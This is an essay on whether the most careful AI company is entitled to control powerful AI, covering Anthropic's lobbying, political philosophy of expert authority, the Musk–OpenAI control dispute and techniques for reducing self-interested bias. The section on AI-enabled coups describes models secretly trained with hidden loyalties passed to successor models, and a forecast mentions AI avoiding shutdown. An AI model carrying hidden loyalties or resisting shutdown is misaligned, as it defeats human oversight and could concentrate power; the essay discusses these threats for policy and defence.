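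Amodei answered some of these charges in his October reply to Calvin. He added in a December post that he would have read every word of the draft bill twice if it had been a serious effort to pass a law. This makes carelessness a more likely explanation than a personal scheme. Carelessness is embarrassing for a chief executive to admit, which gives the admission some credibility, but it also clears him of something worse, so the admission isn't purely against his own interest.

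The coalition's breadth strengthens its case somewhat, because self-interest is a poor explanation for a conclusion shared by people whose interests conflict. But its members may have signed for different reasons. Someone who wants to pause AI probably objects most to the racing, and an accelerationist to the lobbying for regulation, so the number of signatures overstates how many people endorse each charge. Signatures are also subject to selection, because nobody counts the people who read the statement and decided not to sign.

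### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gets its regulators, or the laws they enforce, to serve its interests. 404 Media reported that in October 2025 the venture capitalist David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was replying to an essay in which an Anthropic co-founder called AI "a real and mysterious creature".

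Amodei (2025) answered the charge in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* with a fact that anyone could verify, which is that SB 53, the California law that Anthropic supported, exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. That is good evidence against the claim that Anthropic uses regulation to crush start-ups, but it doesn't address every version of the charge. SB 53 mainly requires large developers to publish safety information, much of which Anthropic already published. Because the law required little new from Anthropic, the company would have supported it whether it was sincere or calculating.

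A capture strategy would probably produce rules that cost rivals more than the company itself, or that protect it from stricter rules. Anthropic's leaked federal bill fits the second description fairly well. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. That risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The bill would also override some state laws.

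Independent evaluators would have to report such a risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment, but the AI companies could pay them, provided the payment didn't depend on the results. The study of auditors suggests that this safeguard is too weak, because the auditors favoured the company they imagined working for even though no payment depended on their answers.

Anthropic's work in the states fits the capture theory less well. Its head of state and local government relations, Cesar Fernandez, told WIRED that transparency and self-reporting were no longer enough for the most powerful AI systems. A company that wanted only weak rules would have little reason to say that, or to push for stricter laws in several states. Some of Amodei's online critics suggest that he wants strict rules to suppress open models, which anyone can download and which compete with Claude. Outsiders can test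 that by checking whether each bill's requirements would be harder for makers of open models to meet, and whether the danger justifies any difference.

Accounts of Anthropic's earlier lobbying also conflict. *What could be more topical on the EAF* relays a critic's argument that the company systematically tried to weaken or kill strong safety rules in the European Union, California and New York. WIRED wrote that Anthropic supported the laws that California and New York passed in 2025. Both can be true if a company bargains for a weaker bill and then supports the result.

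That is close to what happened with SB 1047, a stricter California bill from 2024. Anthropic asked legislators to remove the state's power to enforce safety standards before a catastrophe occurred. Amodei says that he wrote alternative versions himself, and that the governor was almost certain to veto the bill unless at least one large AI company was neutral about it. Amodei may have been right about the politics, but his compromise weakened the bill, and the governor vetoed it anyway.

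Sacks accuses Anthropic of wanting too much regulation, and many safety advocates accuse it of wanting too little. Both could be partly right about different bills, so criticism from both sides doesn't show that the company has found a sensible middle course. But Sacks's theory implies that Anthropic will keep backing rules that burden the industry, while the safety advocates' theory implies that it will weaken such rules when they come close to binding it. The bills it supports in 2027 should help to decide between the two theories.

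### Warnings before a share sale

In September 2026, in a report carried by ABC News as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), the Associated Press asked what AI companies had to gain by warning that their own models were dangerous. It suggested political influence before the midterm elections and money from the coming share sales. Experts told the agency that the companies seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight.

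The timing, which is easy to check, shows that the warnings could have been useful to the companies, but not that the companies made them for that reason. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had been calling for regulation for several years. Its 2023 essay on AI safety partly supports this, since it contains similar warnings and came out more than three years before the share sale. The sale can't explain why Anthropic first gave such warnings, though it might explain why they became louder. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to the company's recent pause in training, which is better evidence than another essay because the company had to give something up.

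Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the agency that talk of unproven threats distracts from AI surveillance, the use of AI in war, the environmental impact of data centres and uncontrolled hacking incidents. This is plausible for the first three but less convincing for hacking, because Amodei called for a slower pace partly because of an attack by OpenAI's agents, which he discussed in detail. Researchers could test the broader claim by measuring whether journalists and legislators paid less attention to present harms after the warnings.

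According to the same report, the companies had treated Coxon's resignation as a chance to present themselves as cautious leaders. Amodei said in a television interview that Coxon hadn't been concerned mainly with Anthropic. According to Soares, who writes as So8res, Coxon disavowed this almost immediately. A company has an obvious interest in how it explains an employee's dissent to the public. Coxon was able to correct the explanation, but outsiders usually hear only the company's version.

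### The critics' own interests

Critics of AI companies also have money, jobs and reputations at stake. The signatories of the MisAnthropic Statement include Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company, and Thomas Wolf, whose company Hugging Face distributes open models. Guillaume Verdon, the founder of the accelerationist movement, runs a technology company too. Their businesses might suffer under stricter regulation and benefit if people trusted Anthropic less. Sacks, who dismissed calls for a slowdown as the work of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", is an investor as well as an adviser to the president.

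The leaders of PauseAI, ControlAI and similar groups don't profit from selling AI, but they depend on donors and volunteers who think AI is extremely dangerous. Some have spent years warning of disaster and would lose standing, and perhaps their jobs, if AI turned out to be easy to control. Most of their friends probably agree with them. By the Anthropic employee's reasoning, that could bias them more than owning shares would. The groups also have a selection effect, since people who become less worried about AI tend to leave.

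These interests are not all equal. A campaigner's salary is tiny compared with a founder's shares in a company worth $1.5 trillion, and a mistaken campaigner can do less direct damage than a mistaken developer. A commenter on Carlsmith's post said that pessimists should also guard against their friends' influence, but that it's reasonable to hold people to a higher standard when they work for a company whose product might destroy the world. That is a good reason to examine the companies harder, but the campaigners' claims still need evidence.

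Soares asks whether it is moral to build something that threatens everyone if you think you can do it more safely than your competitors, and whether being paid billions of dollars changes the answer. He says he has no confident answer about what is right in such circumstances. But his argument that a company in that position has a duty to change those circumstances would be just as strong if Anthropic's founders worked for nothing.

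## From being the safest to being entitled to control

Even if the suspicions about motives are all unfounded and one AI company really is the most careful, it does not follow that this company should control the most powerful AI systems. That conclusion also requires the premise that whoever is most careful is entitled to control, which people who argue for a safety-focused leader rarely state or defend.

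### Estlund's question

An old argument for rule by experts has the same gap. The argument is that political questions have true answers, only a small elite knows them, and people who know the answers should rule, so the elite should rule. Defenders of democracy often deny that there are true answers, or that an elite knows them. According to *Estlund on Epistocracy*, the philosopher David Estlund finds neither denial conclusive and instead disputes that knowing the answers entitles anyone to rule.

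In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) calls this step the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He defines authority as the moral power to require or forbid other people's actions by command. Commands are legitimate, in his terms, if the process that produced them makes it morally permissible to issue and enforce them. Knowing what should be done doesn't give a person authority or legitimacy. A surgeon is allowed to operate mainly because the patient has consented, and most people have never given a government that kind of consent.

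In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund considers filling the gap with the principle that whoever actually knows best may make and enforce the laws. Under that principle, Catholics would have a right to rule if Catholicism were true, and if they were powerful enough, only they would need to decide whether it was true. An AI company far ahead of everyone else could likewise become the only judge of whether it was being careful.

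Estlund himself holds that expertise justifies power only if a wide range of reasonable people could accept the claim to expertise. He excludes crazy or vicious people from that range but includes many who are mistaken. So a researcher who has studied Anthropic's record and thinks that no company is safe enough has a veto, while a rival who objects because he wants to dominate the world himself does not. By this test no AI company has authority over the rest of us now, because informed people disagree about which company is the most careful, even if one side is right.

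Some critics think Estlund's test is too strict. Sensible people also object to democracy, they argue, so if such objections rule out government by experts, they should rule out democracy too, and then nobody may govern. Estlund replies that democracy doesn't require anyone to accept that some citizens are wiser than others. He compares it to a jury trial, whose verdict binds the jailer even when it is wrong, partly because trials do better than chance at finding the truth. Even if the critics are right, an AI company's supporters still need a principle that gives power to careful companies without giving it to everyone convinced of their own virtue.

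Central bankers set interest rates and air traffic controllers give orders to pilots, but a legislature gave these experts their powers and can take them back. Estlund accepts that bosses can be legitimate, and wrote in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006) that his question "is not meant to be rhetorical". A company's record of care could be a good reason for a legitimate body to give it a task, but it isn't a reason for the company to give itself one.

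### Dahl's guardians

The political scientist Robert Dahl tested the case for expert rule by applying it to nuclear weapons, where he thought it was probably at its most persuasive. In *Las armas nucleares* (1985), a lecture given in Chile, he took the word "guardians" from Plato's *Republic* for an elite who understand what the public good is, know how to achieve it, and have the will to pursue it. He treated the idea with respect, saying that the many corrupt and brutal regimes that had used it as an excuse didn't refute it, since democratic ideas would also look poor if judged by their worst uses.

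Dahl objected that decisions about nuclear weapons are moral as well as technical. He asked whether nuclear war could ever be justified, whether a country may threaten it to prevent it, when and against what targets a country might use the weapons, and when it would be better to surrender. Whether a risk is acceptable depends on how likely each outcome is, how good or bad it would be, and whether one cares more about getting the best result or avoiding the worst. Dahl saw no reason to think that the small circle of people who made American nuclear policy were especially good at moral judgement. He suspected that their specialised work might even dull their moral sense.

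AI companies face choices of this kind. Suppose everyone agreed that waiting five more years to build superintelligence would lower the chance of human extinction from 10% to 5%, but that 50 million people would die in the meantime of diseases it could have cured. Five percentage points of risk to eight billion people is 400 million expected deaths, so a simple count favours waiting. Someone who gives great weight to future generations would wait much longer. Someone who thinks we owe more to people who are already ill than to possible victims of an uncertain disaster might not wait at all. Skill at training neural networks doesn't help anyone choose between these views.

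A company could hire moral philosophers, as Anthropic hired Carlsmith. That makes it less likely to overlook a moral question. But philosophers disagree about who should control advanced AI as much as other people do, so a company may also be choosing the answer when it chooses which philosophers to hire.

Shaveko (2024), in *The democracy and substantive justice*, also criticises Dahl's arguments that an elite may not act on what it knows unless the people control it, and that only the people can say who belongs to the elite. Shaveko replies that governing takes virtues and skills that some people inevitably have more of than others. That is surely true, but it doesn't settle who should identify those people or who should remove them if the choice was a mistake.

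### A company that only sells a product

An AI company could reply that Estlund and Dahl were writing about governments, while it sells a product that anyone can decline. It could add that owners usually control what they make without having to prove they are wiser than everyone else. This is a good reply if the product is an ordinary chatbot.

The reply gets weaker as the systems become more dangerous, because people who never use a model still bear the risk that it causes a catastrophe. Few people think a careful private owner has a right to keep a nuclear weapon. The reply fails altogether if the most capable system lets its owner overpower everyone else, because other people could no longer decline anything.

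The philosopher Seth Lazar has examined the power people exercise through AI, much of it held by private companies. In *Power and AI* (2022) he separates three questions: what someone uses power for, how they exercise it, and what right they have to it. A company could use AI for good ends and follow fair procedures, and still be the wrong body to hold so much power over people who have no say in what it does. The safe-leader argument mostly addresses the first question, and partly the second.

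### When somebody has to act

Supporters of a safe leader can accept all this and still object that it ignores the situation. They can argue that if superintelligence could kill everyone and is only a year or two away, and no legitimate authority is dealing with it, then somebody competent has to act.

If a ferry is sinking, its crew are dead, and an off-duty sailor begins telling passengers which lifeboats to board, the passengers ought to obey her even though nobody elected her. Estlund's own theory of normative consent can explain why. He argues that a person can be under an authority they never agreed to if it would have been wrong to refuse. In his example, someone who has helped you a great deal asks you to help clean their garage under their direction. If it would be wrong to say no, you have a duty to follow their directions even if you do say no. The passengers have a much stronger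 reason to follow the sailor's directions than you have to follow your helper's.

Estlund says that normative consent in the garage case creates a duty to obey but no right to use force. The sailor may well be justified in pushing aside a man who is blocking a lifeboat, but she would need a separate justification for it.

The ferry is also an easy case because everyone can see that the water is rising and that the woman taking charge knows how to launch the boats. Her authority ends when the boats reach the shore. She didn't help to sink the ferry, and she isn't selling seats in the boats. But informed people disagree about how close superintelligence is and which company would handle it best. The companies are also helping to cause the emergency, and they profit from the technology they say is creating it.

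The claim that no legitimate authority can act is also doubtful. In June 2026 the US government put export controls on Anthropic's new models within about a week of their release. It has been much slower to pass laws, and the companies may be right that it underestimates the danger. But a government that has considered a risk and decided to accept it isn't absent, even if its decision is wrong. The sailor has authority only because the crew is dead, and merely disagreeing with the captain wouldn't give it to her.

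The emergency argument is convincing for actions that reduce the danger without adding to the actor's power. A company doesn't need anyone's permission to hold back a dangerous model, publish a safety method or warn the public. It needs a much stronger justification to take control of something that affects everyone, and an even stronger one to keep it.

### Who declares the emergency, and when it ends

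In an emergency, a consul of the Roman Republic could name a dictator, usually on the Senate's advice, and the dictator normally had to step down within six months. So one person declared the emergency and another received the power, and everyone knew in advance when it would end. The arrangement worked for centuries, until Sulla and then Julius Caesar, who both commanded armies, held the office without a time limit.

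When an AI company claims emergency powers, it both declares the emergency and gains the power. If it also decides when the emergency is over, it can treat both danger and safety as reasons to stay in charge. It can avoid this self-sealing reasoning by naming a date or an observable event that would end its special role, and by having someone else judge whether the event has occurred.

Emergency powers can last for decades without such a limit. Every US president since 1945 has had sole legal authority to start a nuclear war, according to The Loop's *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons*. The war in which the United States built the bomb ended that year, but the authority remains. *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* argues that no single state can govern nuclear weapons democratically, because most of the people the weapons would affect can't vote there. By that reasoning, even an AI company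 that obeyed the US government completely would lack authority from most of the people it puts at risk.

### Musk's offer of temporary control

OpenAI's founders had to decide in 2017 whether to trust a promise to give up control. OpenAI (2024) published the main emails from their dispute with Musk over the planned for-profit company more than a year before the 2026 trial, which is often described as having revealed the dispute. OpenAI selected the emails while it was a defendant in Musk's lawsuit, so the selection may favor its side.

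Musk's associate Shivon Zilis acted as a go-between. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* shows that in August 2017 she told him Brockman and Sutskever seemed to have one non-negotiable demand, an "ironclad agreement" that no one person would have absolute control of AGI. They could accept a wait of two or three years, but they wanted a guarantee that power over the company would then be spread more widely, whatever happened to the three of them.

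In September Musk proposed a board that would grow to about 16 members. He would be entitled to appoint four of them, so his "initial control" would shrink to a quarter of the seats. He wrote that if everyone else they had invited onto the board was truly against them, "we should probably lose". But his rules required all but one of the existing directors to approve each new member, so any two could block an appointment. If Musk filled his four seats with allies, the board could grow only as fast as they allowed.

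A week later, Sutskever and Brockman objected that although Musk said he didn't want to control the final AGI, he had shown in the negotiations that control was extremely important to him. Musk had suggested that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They disagreed, because the company would matter more than any individual once it was on track to build AGI. Customers and employees who count on being able to leave today's AI companies have the same problem.

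At the trial in May 2026, Altman testified that Musk said he wanted control only in the early days but wouldn't sign a contract to that effect, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). When the other founders asked what would happen to that control if he died, Musk supposedly said that maybe it should pass to his children. Altman was testifying in his own defence about a conversation nine years earlier, so his account deserves some caution, but it fits the worries in the emails. He also told the jury that the founders didn't think any one person should control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are", Fortune (2026) reported. This is close to Estlund's point, because it means that even good intentions wouldn't have entitled Musk to control.

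The founders may also have had less lofty motives. In the same letter, Sutskever and Brockman admitted that the prospect of financial returns within two or three years had kept them from pressing Musk about control. In an unsigned document from August 2017, the writer, apparently Brockman, calls the negotiations "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and asks "What will take me to $1B?", according to PC Gamer's *I read every document in the Musk vs Altman case*. A separate, undated note includes the line "Being the Kings of AI is not so bad." PC Gamer attributes it to Altman but doesn't show that he wrote it.

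None of this makes their objection to Musk wrong, but the same objection applies to small groups. Altman's 2015 plan would have left the hard decisions about AGI to five people. The 2017 letter also questioned whether AGI was truly Altman's primary motivation, yet he went on to run the company. At the trial, OpenAI's lawyer said that the founders had refused to give the keys to "any one person, especially Elon Musk", according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The word "especially" suggests that they objected to Musk in particular as well as to one-person control.

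### AI-enabled coups

Even dictators have needed soldiers to follow orders, officials to do the paperwork and workers to pay taxes, and any of these people could refuse. Ball (2026), in *Introducing Intelligence Age*, warns that AI could remove this check if machines do the fighting and administration, and data centres produce the revenue. Ball works at OpenAI but was giving a personal view.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways in which a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize power:

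- Leaders could replace human staff with AI systems that are loyal to them personally. A general who planned a coup would no longer have to persuade any officers to join.
- Someone could secretly train a model to serve them while it appeared to serve everyone. If that model then helped to build later ones, it could pass on its loyalty, and the later models might end up running armies and government departments.
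- A few people could have exclusive use of the most capable systems. They would then have the equivalent of a huge staff of expert strategists and hackers when nobody else did.

The group could come from a government or an AI company. Solving the technical problem of alignment wouldn't stop it, because an AI that reliably does what its owner wants will also help an owner who wants to seize power. A company could therefore be the best in the world at preventing accidents and still be a dangerous place to concentrate control. Some safety measures even add to this danger. Keeping a model secret and limiting who can use it makes theft and misuse harder, but also gives the few people with access a larger advantage over everyone else.

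Davidson and his co-authors recommend that developers train models to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check for secret loyalties, and share powerful capabilities among several institutions that can watch one another. Nobody can say confidently how likely such a coup is. Armies still need people. Rivals, courts and employees would also have chances to notice a plot. But the precautions are a small burden compared with the harm a coup would do, and a company whose leaders have no intention of staging one loses little by adopting them.

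Amodei shares much of this worry. He wrote in June 2026 that AI may soon be so capable that it "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies". He cited the East India Company, a trading firm that came to rule much of India, as a warning about private power. To restrain governments, he suggested giving judges or a legal panel an off switch for autonomous weapons, and giving anyone facing government action an AI at least as capable as the one the government uses against them. To restrain companies, he wanted regulation and more internal separation of powers than private firms usually have.

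This explicitly rejects the idea that being careful entitles a company to control. But Amodei thought that powerful AI might be a year or two away, and complained in the same essay that Congress can take several years to act. If he is right about both, companies will have the power before most of the checks on it exist. Someone who believes this has a reason to delay the most powerful systems until the checks are in place, even if the systems would be safe.

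### Giving AI to everyone

Altman's answer is that nobody should be in control. In April 2026, after an alleged arson attack on his home, he criticised the urge to control AGI and proposed sharing the technology, PC Gamer reported. In the principles he published for OpenAI later that month, he promised to "resist the potential of this technology to consolidate power" and called for democratic processes, rather than AI labs alone, to settle key decisions about AI. In June, OpenAI added the goal of giving everyone on Earth "a personal AGI".

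Sharing a technology can mean letting people use it, letting them own copies, having several competing suppliers, or giving people a say in decisions about it. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* points out that Altman emphasises access for users and doesn't offer a range of competing providers. On that plan, OpenAI could stay at the centre while presenting itself as a force for decentralisation. A billion people with a personal AGI running on OpenAI's computers would have a very useful service, but OpenAI could change it or switch it off. Altman can imagine periods when the company would have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience". That may be wise, but the principles specify neither who would decide nor a democratic process for any of the key decisions.

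Wide distribution also suits OpenAI's business. Altman cites universal prosperity as the reason for buying huge amounts of computing power and building data centres around the world, but a company that only wanted customers would do the same. OpenAI's 2018 Charter promised to minimise conflicts of interest that could compromise broad benefit, according to Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals* (2026), but OpenAI's 2026 principles don't repeat that promise.

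Meta has gone further by letting people download some of its models and run them on their own machines, which gives away real control. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in 2024 that selling access to models wasn't Meta's business, and that he didn't want the company to depend on a competitor's closed system. So Meta had less to lose than OpenAI by giving models away, and something to gain. In 2025 Zuckerberg promised "personal superintelligence" for everyone, but said Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly.

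He had good reason to be cautious, because distribution makes misuse easier. If one user in a million wanted to cause mass deaths, a billion users would include a thousand such people. Safeguards that stopped 99% of them would still leave ten. Ball argues that power is poorly balanced both in a world where any malicious individual can easily harm thousands or millions of people and in one that a single company dominates.

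How much it helps to distribute control of powerful AI depends on whether other people can stop the harm. Suppose each holder has an independent 2% chance of trying something terrible. With five holders, the chance of at least one attempt is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. If the danger is an engineered plague that nobody can stop after its release, five holders are almost five times as dangerous as one. Now suppose the danger is an attempt to seize power, which a sole holder would succeed in doing but the other four holders could defeat nine times out of ten. Having five holders then lowers the risk of a successful seizure from 2% to about 1%. In this model, five holders are safer than one against a seizure of power only if the others defeat more than about 79% of attempts.

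This supports allowing wider access to some capabilities than to others. A model that can find legal arguments or expose corruption helps people resist a would-be ruler if many of them can use it, and people with bad intentions can do little harm with it. Giving many people a model that can design a plague doesn't protect anyone's freedom. Ball similarly wants collective control to be as narrow as possible and to cover only a small class of serious risks.

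Somebody still has to decide which capabilities belong in that class. If a company releases the weights of a dangerous model (the numbers that make it work), anyone can copy them, so the release can't be undone. The company has made that decision for everyone the model might harm, and its commitment to sharing power doesn't give it the authority to do so.

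## Tests a reasoner can apply

A company that decides which capabilities are too dangerous to release is judging its own case, at least until somebody else has the power to decide. So is an official who argues that their country must lead, or a critic who has spent years opposing AI companies. Each of them can test their own argument in several ways, most of which take little effort, but the evidence that these tests work is mixed.

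### Replacing one's own name with a rival's

A reasoner can test their argument by writing it down, replacing their own name with that of a rival they distrust, and asking whether they would still accept it. If they wouldn't, they have to say which fact about themselves makes the difference and how a stranger could check it. This test catches special pleading, in which people exempt themselves from a rule they apply to everyone else, but it won't catch an argument that is equally bad whoever makes it.

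People judge a proposal partly by whose name is on it. In 2002 the psychologist Ifat Maoz and colleagues reported that Israeli Jews thought less of a real Israeli peace proposal when the researchers attributed it to Palestinians. The study shows that this bias exists, but it doesn't show that deliberately swapping the names corrects it.

*Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias* (Lu, Miazek and Bocian, 2025) reports encouraging results for a related remedy. Nearly 700 people typed out tongue twisters. A "decider" then split a £1 loss between each participant and another person, who had supposedly made about half as many mistakes. Some participants lost only 25p, which was unfair but good for them, and others lost 75p, which was fair. They then rated the decider's moral character. The self-interest bias disappeared among participants who had first read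 a short explanation of how self-interest distorts such ratings, with advice to judge by the rules rather than by who benefits.

They had also just answered a quiz question about whether people should judge that way, so some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. In a later experiment with 641 people, Lu and his co-authors combined the explanation with requiring participants to justify their ratings, and found no evidence that the combination helped.

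A reasoner can cheat on the name test by picking a rival so disreputable that any difference seems decisive. A competitor with a similar public record is a better choice. A reasoner can also cheat by citing a difference that nobody can check, such as their own sincerity.

### Considering the opposite

After reading a piece of evidence, a reasoner can ask how they would have judged it if it had supported the opposite conclusion. This catches the habit of looking hard for flaws only in unwelcome results.

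Two experiments in *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) tested whether considering the opposite possibility reduces bias. In the first, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read about research on whether it deters murder. The experimenters told some of them to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have rated the same study the same way if its results had favoured the other side. In the second, participants tested a hypothesis about someone's personality, and either instructions or the wording of the materials prompted some of them to consider the opposite possibility. In both experiments, considering the opposite reduced bias more than the appeal to fairness did. One likely reason is that people who already think they are fair don't know what to change when told to be fair.

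The technique also helps experts. In 2000 Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer studied anchoring, people's tendency to shift their estimates towards a number they have just heard. Experts valuing a used car were less affected by a suggested price when they first listed arguments against it.

A company whose model has just passed a safety test could ask whether it would have accepted the result if the model had failed. A critic who reads that Anthropic delayed a model for commercial reasons could ask whether they would have accepted equally weak evidence that it did so for safety.

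People can list weak objections and dismiss them without seriously testing their view. Asking for more objections doesn't necessarily fix this, and asking for one or two serious ones is probably better. In 2002 the psychologist Lawrence Sanna and colleagues found that people who had to think of ten ways an event could have turned out differently became surer that the outcome had been inevitable, apparently because thinking of ten was so hard.

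### Imagining that the plan has failed

In a premortem, a technique that the psychologist Gary Klein made popular, a team imagines that its plan has already ended in disaster. Each member privately writes down why, then the team compares answers. The exercise is meant to reduce overconfidence and let people raise doubts without seeming disloyal.

Supporters of the premortem, in which a team imagines that its plan has failed and explains why, often claim that it makes people about 30% better at identifying the causes of a future failure. The 1989 experiments behind that figure showed that people give more reasons for an event when they imagine that it has certainly happened, but didn't show that the extra reasons were right. In a later study, students judged a university's plan for a flu epidemic, and a premortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than listing pros and cons did. Lowering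 confidence is useful for an overconfident team, but it could make a cautious team too pessimistic.

The lesson an AI company's staff draw from imagining a disaster depends on which disaster they imagine. If they imagine only that a careless rival overtook them and lost control of its models, they'll conclude that they should have moved faster. They should also imagine that they kept the lead and caused the catastrophe themselves, and that nobody was ready because their own releases had sped everyone up.

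### Forecasts and likelihood ratios set in advance

A forecast is useful only if it specifies an event, a threshold, a date and someone to judge the result. Writing these down exposes moving targets, because others will notice if someone later loosens the claim. A stopping condition is a forecast of this kind that also specifies an action to take based on the result.

The reasoner can then write down the event's likelihood ratio. Suppose someone is 70% confident that Anthropic's example improves its rivals. They think there is a 50% chance that a leading rival will adopt something like the company's 14-day wait within a year if they are right, and a 10% chance if they are wrong. If a rival does so, their confidence should rise to about 92%. If none does, it should fall to about 56%. Committing to these figures in advance keeps them from counting both outcomes as evidence for their view, which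 would violate the expected-posterior rule.

However, people don't always change their minds as much as their own probabilities imply they should. For his 2005 book on expert political judgement, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts for probabilities of this kind before events took place, then compared how far they changed their minds with how far their answers implied they should. Those who had been right came fairly close. Many who had been wrong changed their minds much less than they should have, saying, for example, that they had nearly been right or that the predicted event would still happen eventually. Recording the probabilities beforehand let other people measure this bias, though it didn't remove it.

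The easiest way to cheat is to forecast only things that are almost certain to happen. Forecasters can also cheat by making dozens of forecasts and mentioning only the successes, so they should publish the full list before the first forecast comes due.

### Agreeing on a test with an opponent

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a test together and say beforehand what each result would mean. This should stop either side from choosing a test it is sure to pass.

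Collaborations between people who disagree rarely end with one side conceding. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics for about eight weeks. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was still about 20%, and the sceptics' was about 0.1%. But the two groups identified events that should narrow the gap somewhat, such as an independent evaluator finding before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

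Anthropic and some of its critics could do the same for the race to the top. They might agree on a list of costly safety practices and on how many rivals would have to adopt them by a set date for the theory to count as a success. Anthropic could weaken the test by choosing its mildest critic as a partner, and both sides could avoid having to concede by setting the date too far in the future.

### Real dissenters and appointed ones

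Many organisations appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the majority. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, thinks real dissenters work much better.

Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) includes Nemeth's account of an experiment comparing devil's advocates with real dissenters. Each participant discussed how much compensation someone should receive, and learned that two others also favoured a low sum. In some groups a third person argued for a high one. Participants believed either that this was the person's own opinion or that the experimenter had asked them to play devil's advocate. Nemeth's team had scripted the arguments so that they were identical in both cases. Participants then listed their thoughts. Those who faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of further support for their original view, while those who faced a real dissenter thought more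 broadly. In a follow-up, real dissent also led to more and better solutions than devil's advocacy did, even when participants knew the advocate agreed with the position they were arguing.

In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that a majority's power comes from its unanimity, and that a single challenger can free others to think for themselves even if the challenger is wrong. Role-played dissent is weaker, partly because nobody can really argue with someone who is pretending.

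These studies measured people's thoughts and solutions rather than whether they reached the right decision. They still suggest that a company should find someone who already disagrees with its plan instead of asking a supporter to argue against it. That may be difficult, since few such people join an AI company or stay there. A company can also employ one well-known dissenter, ignore their advice, and cite their presence as proof that it is open-minded.

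### Accountability and better excuses

Having to explain a decision to other people is often not a good remedy for bias. Beck (2017), in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, quotes Tetlock as saying that "most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice".

*Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) showed that how people reason depends on whom they expect to answer to and whether they have already taken a position. The researchers asked 325 people about affirmative action, university tuition, a nuclear freeze and the death penalty. Some answered anonymously. Others expected to defend their views to a liberal, to a conservative, or to someone whose opinions they didn't know. Half wrote down their thoughts before taking a position and half afterwards, and the researchers scored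 how far those thoughts recognised and connected different sides of an issue.

People who knew their audience's views tended to shift their own towards them. People who didn't know, and who hadn't yet taken a position, were more self-critical and tried to anticipate objections. Those who had already committed themselves spent most of their effort justifying what they had said. Tetlock calls this bolstering, and gives President Lyndon Johnson's persistence in Vietnam as a famous example.

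Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the research in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* and concluded that accountability works best when people learn about it before they form an opinion. They should also not know the audience's views, and should believe that the audience is well informed, wants accuracy, cares more about how they reason than what they conclude, and has a legitimate reason to ask. If people think the audience has no right to influence them, they may defend their views harder.

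Even demanding reasons in advance may not be enough. In three experiments with 2,239 people, Lu and colleagues found that making participants justify their moral judgements didn't reduce self-interest bias. Those participants faced little real scrutiny and no consequences, so the result doesn't show that serious accountability fails. *Do the Right Thing*, an experiment with staff from several advertising agencies, found that accountability could lead them to stress information acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information.

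An AI company's chief executive usually works in conditions that discourage self-criticism. Investors want growth, employees mostly believe in the company, and journalists ask about decisions it has already made. Amodei's October reply to Calvin is an example, since he was defending past choices to a known critic. He still admitted some mistakes, so bolstering is only a tendency. A company would probably reason better if, before committing to a decision, it explained the plan to well-informed outsiders whose views it didn't already know.

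### A controlled trial of an intelligence method

Intelligence agencies in the United States and Britain teach a method called analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) to reduce confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. An analyst draws a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, and rates how well each piece of evidence fits each hypothesis. They then add up only the ratings that count against each hypothesis and prefer the one with the least against it.

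Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) is wrong to score hypotheses only by the evidence against them. Suppose five pieces of evidence are rated from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent). One hypothesis gets 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, and another gets 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. ACH ranks the second higher because its negative ratings total −1 rather than −2, even though the first has much stronger support. Likelihood ratios avoid this problem because they count evidence both for and against a hypothesis.

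*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports a randomised trial with 50 British intelligence analysts. Half were trained in analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) for half a day and had to use it, while the others could use any approach. Each analyst had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, given the size of each tribe and 12 facts about him, such as his languages and whether he had a job. The right answer was the Conda, with a probability of 46%.

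| What analysts did | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Took the tribes' sizes into account | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Checked how far their conclusion depended on their assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own earlier ratings | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

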